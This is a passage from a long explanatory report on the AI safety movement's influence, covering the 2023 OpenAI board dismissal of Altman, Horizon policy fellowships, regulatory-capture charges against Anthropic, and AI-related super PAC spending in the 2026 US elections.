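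The law firm WilmerHale examined the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board, which had an interest in ending the matter, never published the full report. Still, the summary is more favorable to the old directors than OpenAI needed it to be, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

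The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI advised in the company's favor and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to profit, so the trial did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

### Why the directors lost

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but to control OpenAI in practice they also needed money and the ability to keep its staff working and its computing power running under somebody else. The employees' letter threatening to quit is the best evidence that they lacked this ability. Most employees worked for the for-profit business and stood to gain from its growth, and Microsoft's offer to hire them removed much of the risk of quitting. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

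The directors could legally have refused to give in. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a particular company. But if OpenAI had been destroyed, its employees would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board would have had no control over the technology.

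Poor communication made the lack of support worse. WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without telling key stakeholders in advance. After the directors put Murati in charge, she pressed them for a fuller justification. If they couldn't satisfy her, they had little chance of satisfying employees who knew only the public statement. The directors had kept the plan secret because Sutskever thought Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them. But this meant that nobody whose support they would need the next morning knew of the plan either.

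The directors also made too little evidence public. They released only a few sentences, although they had a 52-page memo. Much of its content came out only in litigation, two or more years later. Publishing examples in November 2023 might have given some employees pause, and would have made it harder to portray the removal as "an evil coup". The directors might still have failed, because Murati had supplied most of the screenshots and still led the signatures for Altman's return. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not acted quickly. Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, one more conversation with Murati before the vote might have helped the directors more than publishing any document.

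The last possibility is that the case against Altman was weak. Sutskever's own testimony supports this more than anything his opponents said. He had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the safety-board incident, had gone through the review. He called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

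The board may still have been right to remove Altman, even though it prepared its case poorly. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but it could still have justified it. Schizer testified that if Altman had falsely said a model needed no safety review, no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati has since said under oath that he did something close to this. However, her account and Sutskever's memo are not independent evidence, because so much of the memo's material came from her. The directors had good reason to distrust Altman and to commission an investigation like WilmerHale's, but they had not yet done the work needed to persuade others to accept his dismissal.

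### Was it an effective altruist coup?

The accusation that effective altruists had seized OpenAI came a year after the collapse of FTX damaged their reputation, and it has some basis. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of a British charity at the center of the movement. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic, which he thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in 2025, she traced Toner's connections to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky and, through Karnofsky's marriage, to the Amodeis.

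The merger talks are the strongest evidence for the accusation, because a merger would have given OpenAI's staff and models to a company that people from the AI safety movement had founded. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. She disputed his account soon after his testimony became public, the Marketing AI Institute reported. But the talks began after Altman's dismissal, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company, so they are better evidence of whom some directors trusted in an emergency than of why they fired him.

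The votes are hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists staged a coup. Toner and McCauley held two of the six board seats and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone before he approached Toner, and had at one point supported removing her from the board. He also opposed the merger. D'Angelo kept his seat under the settlement that brought Altman back, which would be surprising if he had been part of a conspiracy.

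The directors' defenders reply that the board acted over candor, not AI risk. Fan and Nguyen (2025) wrote in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that AI safety concerns were offered as the rationale, but the board's statement did not give safety as a reason for the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development. That is good evidence against the popular view that the directors panicked about a dangerous model.

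But candor and AI risk are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI. A director who expects AI to become dangerous has more reason than most to insist on honest answers, and one of the alleged lies concerned a safety review. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit board's oversight was meaningful at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The board fired Altman over doubts about his honesty, but fear of AI probably helps explain why at least some of the directors thought they could not wait to act.

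### What each side learned

People who still favor seeking influence have mostly blamed the events of November 2023 on poor preparation and governance design. They think safety-minded directors should win over senior staff before they act, investigate before they accuse, and keep enough outside support to survive a fight with investors. Later governance structures are meant to avoid the same failure. Defenders of board seats can also point out that without independent directors, Sutskever would have had nobody to take his concerns to.

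Opponents conclude that the movement gained much less from the seats than it gave up for them. Open Philanthropy had lent OpenAI its good name since 2017, as Hoffman complained, and when directors close to the movement finally used their power, they lost it within five days. The attempt may also have left OpenAI with less internal scrutiny than before. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after the company dissolved her team in late 2024. Olson wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (April 2026) that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI but that another such dismissal was unlikely.

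Sutskever, who fired Altman and then asked for his return, told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion. He had earlier testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at getting power, and that choosing that person will be a lot like choosing between politicians. He thought it was very hard for a saint to get the job, but worth trying.

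## Government posts and policy networks

A government can bind every AI company, while OpenAI's directors could try to restrain only their own. But few legislators or officials know much about AI, so they depend on people who can explain it to them. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk have spent heavily on supplying those people.

In the usual arrangement, a foundation pays think tanks to study AI risk and a nonprofit to train fellows. The nonprofit offers a fellow to a senator's office or an agency, which gets a full-time expert for a year or two at no cost. The fellow briefs the boss, helps draft bills and suggests people to consult, who may include researchers at a think tank with the same funder. Afterwards the office may hire the fellow, who can later hire others. The funder gains influence through the people whose training and salaries it paid for, without having to ask anyone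 for a vote.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022, runs the best-known program of this kind. Horizon explained its method in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Fellows first train with people who have long experience in Washington. They then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match, and Horizon pays for the placement. A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency.

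These temporary jobs can have lasting effects. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a case for donating to Horizon, reported that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon has also added a grade for fellows with about 12 or more years of experience, who may advise senior decision-makers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

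### Appointments in London and Washington

In 2023 the British government committed £100 million of public money to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit that studied the most advanced models, and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. That April, Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI" and disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic. The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. It also worked with the evaluation team that had started inside Christiano's nonprofit and later became METR. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

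Ministers knew Hogarth's views and investments when they picked him, because he had published both. Voters could hold the ministers responsible for the choice, which is harder to do when a foundation pays a fellow.

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. He had helped invent the method that made chatbots usable, which trains models on human ratings. He had also worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects a majority of the company's board, to take the government job. A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity.

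Few people qualified for the job lacked such ties. Most researchers who study loss of control have worked at AI companies or taken grants from the same few donors, so a rule strict enough to exclude Christiano would have excluded much of the field. He removed his most direct conflict of interest by leaving the trust. The government could also still redirect the institute, as it did in 2025.

### What Politico documented and what it implied

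In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its facts were mostly solid, since they came from the organizations' own web pages or from documents whose contents those organizations confirmed:

- Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows. Fellows worked for the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI, and had come straight from OpenAI.
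- Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million that spring, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million since before its launch in 2019.
- Jeff Alstott of RAND had written a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients of one email to keep the document and his name off the public internet.
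- Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document valued ideological diversity, and the line about shared interests had since disappeared from Horizon's page.

Politico also implied that the fellows had changed what lawmakers wrote, but it gave no example of a fellow inserting a clause or altering a senator's view. Several offices played down the fellows' roles. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and a Senate committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. Offices have an obvious reason to say this, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

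The other implication was that the network served the business interests of OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to afford it. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed only at frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. He also denied that money motivated the funders, and Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The companies' positions don't fit a common plan very well. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

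RAND said its funders could not influence its findings, and that Alstott had wanted the plan kept quiet only because it was unfinished. CSET said it chose its own research. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Lazzaro (2023) soon used stronger terms, writing in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" fits Alstott's email, but not fellowships that Horizon listed on its website.

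### Scrutiny after 2023

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's and Cari Tuna's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also came closer than Politico to linking fellows to a policy. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at a House committee and another studying them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

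Horizon answered that host offices decide what fellows do. A person close to the institute said the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Horizon has since worked with conservatives as well. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a joint event with the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

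Suspicion later spread to groups outside government. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) reported on the backers of organizations that warn about AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* found that effective altruists had helped start Humans First, a campaign that asked Donald Trump to have the government approve powerful models before release. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter, but some of the president's allies wondered whether the campaign was a front for large donors.

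Some of this scrutiny exaggerates the sums. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan report from the Bull Moose Project, centers its case on $5.9 billion already spent by a "donor class", including $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. By Justen's count, most of those grants had nothing to do with AI.

### How other interests place people

Outside groups have long paid for staff in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since 1973, and both Zwetsloot and Levine cited its program in Horizon's defense. The comparison is fair in that both programs place externally funded staff, but a scientific society mostly wants lawmakers to know some science, whereas Open Philanthropy had a particular view of which AI risks mattered most.

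A closer parallel is a center at New York University, started with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, that since 2017 has paid for lawyers to work on climate and environmental cases in the offices of state attorneys general. Opponents called this renting out law enforcement. The center was at least open about its cause, while Horizon says it has none. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's blueprint for AI rights, instead compared Open Philanthropy with the network of former Google executive Eric Schmidt, "planting various people in various places".

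Defense companies rely more on hiring people after they leave government. The Government Accountability Office found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 former Pentagon officials in 2019. An official who hopes for such a job may be lenient with a future employer while still in office, and the public learns of the job only afterwards, if at all.

US law requires different disclosures for each method:

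| Method | Who uses it | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying officials directly | Companies, trade associations, larger advocacy groups | Quarterly reports of spending, issues and the bodies lobbied, above certain thresholds |
| Paying for staff inside an office | Horizon, scientific societies, the New York University center | Private foundations' grants; Senate offices must also report who pays an outside-funded fellow |
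| Funding think tanks | Foundations, defense contractors, technology companies | Private foundations' grants, but usually not other donors' names |
| Hiring former officials | Defense contractors and most other industries | Little, though some officials must wait before lobbying their old colleagues |

A company must normally report sending someone to persuade a senator about an AI bill, but a nonprofit that pays the senator's adviser on the same bill doesn't have to file a lobbying report, because the adviser counts as staff. Donors can also give through intermediaries such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which has passed millions to Horizon from accounts whose individual donors it doesn't have to name.

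Conflict-of-interest rules don't close this gap, because they mostly concern financial gain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted a stricter standard than disclosure, telling Politico that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. That standard would bar Horizon's AI fellows from most of the work they are placed to do and stop many environmental and scientific fellows from using their expertise.

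### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. It doesn't require bribery. The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how bank regulators came to share the banks' models and assumptions before the 2008 financial crisis. AI is vulnerable to this "cognitive capture" because so many of the experts work at AI companies.

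On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark had written an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

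The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging regulatory capture should show that the industry intended to shift a policy, that the policy shifted in its favor, and that the public was worse off as a result. Anthropic certainly lobbied, but it is less clear that it gained, because the main duties in SB 53, the California law it supported, fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every startup. A federal approval system would be better evidence for Sacks, since approval costs a small company proportionately more. Axios reported that by July 2026 Dario Amodei wanted an agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, which is much closer than SB 53 to the licensing that Clark had opposed three years earlier.

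Whether such rules would be worse for the public depends on how dangerous AI is, which studies of lobbying can't settle. In Reason, the economist Bruce Yandle applied his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to Altman's call for regulation. Baptists backed bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons and bootleggers backed them for profit, and laws with both kinds of supporter tend to last. Anthropic is unusual in having both moral and commercial motives for supporting regulation. Its commercial motive is a good reason to check its proposals closely, but doesn't show that its warnings about AI are wrong.

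### The standards body and the reaction of September 2026

Critics made the charge again when companies began to propose a regulator. In April, Thomas (2026) suggested one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers under federal supervision. Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis called for such a body in July, and the White House was soon reported to be considering a version.

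The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argued that an industry-funded body could hire experts and change its tests faster than a government agency could. It also cited the conservative complaint that bodies like FINRA are private, opaque and unaccountable. Amodei's preferred model, the Federal Aviation Administration, is a public agency but has its own history of regulatory capture. It let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

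In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September plan for a coordinated slowdown, Amodei noted that some cooperation between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Hassabis and Elon Musk joined Altman in backing the plan's general direction. In the Chinese news analysis *保安全还是保速度？* (2026), 吕 pointed out that Anthropic's coming share sale made people more suspicious of its motives.

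Critics on both the right and the left objected to the call. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) presented it as an attempt to "form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and ask for nothing in return. Sacks preferred to discipline them through liability for harm. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

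In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the most detailed criticism, though he believed Amodei was sincere. He objected that Amodei wanted to impose Anthropic's existing testing on everyone. He also doubted that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned the same, the money would come from people invested in the company. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the government requires their presence and can punish the bank.

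Karpf is right about enforcement, but he was wrong to conclude that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory, and had already asked for an agency that could block Anthropic's models. A better test of regulatory capture would be whether Anthropic resists the parts of a bill that would burden it more than its rivals. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave critics some reason to worry.

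Companies that oppose regulation lobby too. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described how IBM and its allies spent months talking to lawmakers about frontier models. Afterwards Representative Jay Obernolte said that more of his colleagues doubted the models were so dangerous. He called licensing "the wrong path", though by 2026 he was sponsoring the bill that would require licensed auditors. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, promised that a slowdown would not happen. Gage documents that venture capitalists have also paid for much of the campaign against AI rules. When an industry weakens regulation for its own benefit, Carpenter calls it corrosive capture. It deserves the same scrutiny as an attempt to strengthen rules against rivals.

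### Did secrecy or influence damage trust?

Some critics would have objected to the network even if it had been completely open. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought it was steering Congress toward the wrong problems, and a complete list of donors would not have changed their minds. Sacks attacked Anthropic for lobbying that it did largely in public. Openness even helped the critics, who found many of the fellows and grants on Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's websites.

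The undisclosed parts also gave people who had no quarrel with AI safety a reason for suspicion. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics's board, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Alstott's request for secrecy and Zwetsloot's silence about funding made ordinary policy work look like something to hide. By contrast, NBC told its audience who helped to fund a journalism fellow's salary, as the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted, so viewers could judge the story for themselves.

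How far trust fell is uncertain. Offices of both parties kept taking Horizon fellows. Nolan and Forlini observed that public worry about AI seemed to grow when Trump officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026. Trust probably fell most among researchers and watchdog groups that might otherwise have been allies. Advocates could have avoided some of this loss by disclosing their funding and publishing their proposals sooner, but not the part caused by disagreement about which AI risks matter.

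Congress could also depend less on outside fellows if it rebuilt the expertise it lost when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Moran (2026) argued for doing so in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary.

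## Spending on elections

In 2022 a donor from the effective altruism movement spent heavily on a congressional race in Oregon. In 2026 AI safety donors financed a network of committees that spent in races across the country, against a rival network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president.

### How the money travels

Donors have three main routes into US federal elections:

- **Gifts to a candidate.** An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to Cameron (2026), in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*. The primary and the general election count separately. Companies may not give to federal candidates at all.
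- **Super PACs.** These committees may take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on ads for or against candidates. They may not coordinate that spending with a candidate, and they must name their donors.
- **Nonprofits.** A social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), may campaign as long as that isn't its main activity, and it usually doesn't have to name its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit's name.

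Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit, half in February 2026 and half in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The company announced the gifts, although it could have kept them private.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders gave their own money to super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to one that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican one, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

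The condition on Anthropic's gifts is less restrictive than it seems. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, as Axios (2026) noted, and it passed nearly $10 million to one of them in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money need not have come from Anthropic, which had given $20 million of the more than $80 million the nonprofit had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But when Anthropic pays for policy work that the nonprofit would have done anyway, other donors' money becomes available for campaigns. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), was therefore close to the likely effect, although it was wrong about the legal terms.

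Super PACs disclose their donors late. Their last reports before the November 3 election covered the period up to October 14, so voters could not see who gave in the final weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an investigation by The Intercept, the industry's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

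### Carrick Flynn's primary

Carrick Flynn worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown before running for Congress in Oregon's new 6th district in 2022. His main issue was preventing pandemics. Many effective altruists gave to his campaign, and some traveled to Oregon to knock on doors. The super PAC Protect Our Future spent far more than they gave, putting more than $10 million into supporting Flynn, an exceptionally large sum for a House primary. It was financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud at FTX came to light six months after the primary.

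Flynn received about 18% of the vote in the Democratic primary that May. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%. Protect Our Future had spent roughly $800 for each of Flynn's votes.

Observers in Oregon thought the money had hurt Flynn. Few people in the district had heard of him before the ads began, and one of the first things they learned was that a cryptocurrency billionaire from outside the state wanted him elected. House Majority PAC, which has close ties to Democratic leaders in Congress, then also spent about $1 million supporting him. It had received $6 million from Bankman-Fried that spring, and Flynn's rivals jointly condemned it for taking sides. Some of Flynn's supporters in effective altruism later agreed that the number of ads had annoyed voters and distracted them from his platform. Flynn could not privately ask for fewer, because the law barred Protect Our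 Future from coordinating with him.

The money probably helped Flynn as well. Without it, a first-time candidate with few local endorsements would have been unlikely to come second in a crowded field. It made him known quickly but also gave voters a reason to distrust him.

### Who spent in 2026

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports a national AI law that would override state laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

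Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents to deter other politicians from opposing the industry. Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

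Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, a few months after that group started. Public First has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Two other groups often spent on the same side. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, financed You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street financed Dream NYC.

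The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards. Carson told CNBC that a federal law could reasonably override state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively.

Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted candidates they considered too close to the industry. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance has raised $11.7 million from donors who include AI company employees and teachers' unions. The group told reporters that it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", an unusual aim for a group with donors who work in AI. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

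### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting rules and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final law but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

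The industry's network had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores when Public First made its first purchase supporting him, for $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports that by primary day, June 23, safety groups had spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him.

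Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Published figures for the race differ because they cover different groups. Rogelberg's $19 million includes Public First's allies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put Public First's own spending at about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. By any of these figures, far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

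Money may not have decided the race. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but to someone with much the same position on AI. Bores said afterward that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

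Flynn and Bores were each AI safety donors' largest bet of the election year, and each lost a contested Democratic primary to an established local politician. But Bores had two advantages that Flynn lacked: he was an elected official with a record on AI, and he could point to the billionaires who were attacking him.

### Why the totals disagree

Public First reports that it spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Gage puts spending by all the safety and populist groups up to November 6 at only $44.4 million, using a tracker that the publication Transformer built from federal filings.

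The tracker counts what super PACs spend for or against federal candidates. Public First's own figure probably also includes its nonprofit's ads about AI policy, its research and its staff. Anthropic's terms restricted up to $40 million of the network's income to that kind of spending. If both totals are accurate, the tracker leaves out at least $18 million of Public First's spending, and probably much more, because the tracker's $44.4 million includes other groups. The tracker's total is therefore the better measure of how much safety and populist groups spent on elections, while Public First's is more useful for judging the size of the organization.

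Super PACs had to file reports on the final weeks of the campaign by December 3. These reports list late donors but should not change the spending totals much, because super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two.

Other published totals also measure different things:

- Curi's figure of $48 million for the safety side adds gifts from individual donors, such as AI researchers, to spending by groups.
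- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the total at more than $180 million, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, including money not yet spent.
- The $250 million in the headline of White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes cryptocurrency. White's tracker attributes about $79 million of it to AI super PACs, somewhat more than Gage's $72.3 million.

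AI money was a small part of election spending. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The AI groups accounted for about 2% of that. Elon Musk alone gave around $445 million, most of it unrelated to these networks.

### Did the money change who won?

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this with Fairshake, which claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Public First had a lower win rate, with 10 wins in 17 races, but this may only be because it took on harder races.

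A better test is to ask how many results one could have predicted without knowing about the AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026, so a simple prediction for contested races is that the Democrat wins and the Republican loses. Here is how it does on the main candidates that Gage lists:

| Group | What happened in November | Results that party predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Four Democrats it backed won; four Republicans lost and one won | 8 of 9 |
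| Leading the Future | Three Republicans it backed lost; one Democrat won | 4 of 4 |
| Populist groups | Nine Republicans and one Democrat they opposed lost | 9 of 10 |

A candidate's party predicts 21 of the 23 results. One exception was Nebraska, where Republican senator Pete Ricketts faced an independent rather than a Democrat. Public First had spent $263,000 to help him in his primary, but Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

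In Florida's 25th district, the AI industry's network supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported Scott Singer, a Republican, the reverse of the party split an outsider might expect. Moskowitz won, which the national swing to the Democrats probably explains better than AI spending does.

The type of seat matters too. Scott Wiener won in San Francisco, where the only question was which Democrat would win. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques in his primary. Legislators had redrawn the district to favor his party, but Democrat Shomari Figures held the seat. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican incumbent after Public First spent $600,000 against that incumbent. It is hard to credit the ads for his win, since many other Democrats unseated Republicans without them.

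The populist groups' perfect record should also be treated with caution. They claim 11 defeats in 11 attempts, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they had ten targets. The most interesting is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, because the swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. But he had nearly lost to another Democrat in 2022, so he may have been vulnerable anyway.

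Political scientists would not expect ads to have decided many of these general elections. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman examined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose their usual party.

If safety money changed who sits in Congress, it most likely did so in primaries, by helping to choose which Democrats would benefit from the swing in November. Rutinel is a plausible example, since You Can Push Back spent $977,000 to support him in his primary. Public First's candidates had won 10 of their 11 primaries by early July, with Bores the only loser. But Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 already held, and both networks backed many candidates who were already favored. Comparing Rutinel with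 similar candidates who got no AI money would give better evidence of the money's effect than either record.

### Objections to the safety money

The safety side depends heavily on one company for money. After its second gift, Anthropic had supplied as much as two-fifths of what Public First Action had raised. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, treats Anthropic's gifts and those of OpenAI's executives as parts of the same effort to buy influence over AI rules. The two networks want different rules, but both want more members of Congress who are grateful to them. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given to Public First Action. The group doesn't publish a list of donors, so outsiders can't tell how well it would manage without Anthropic.

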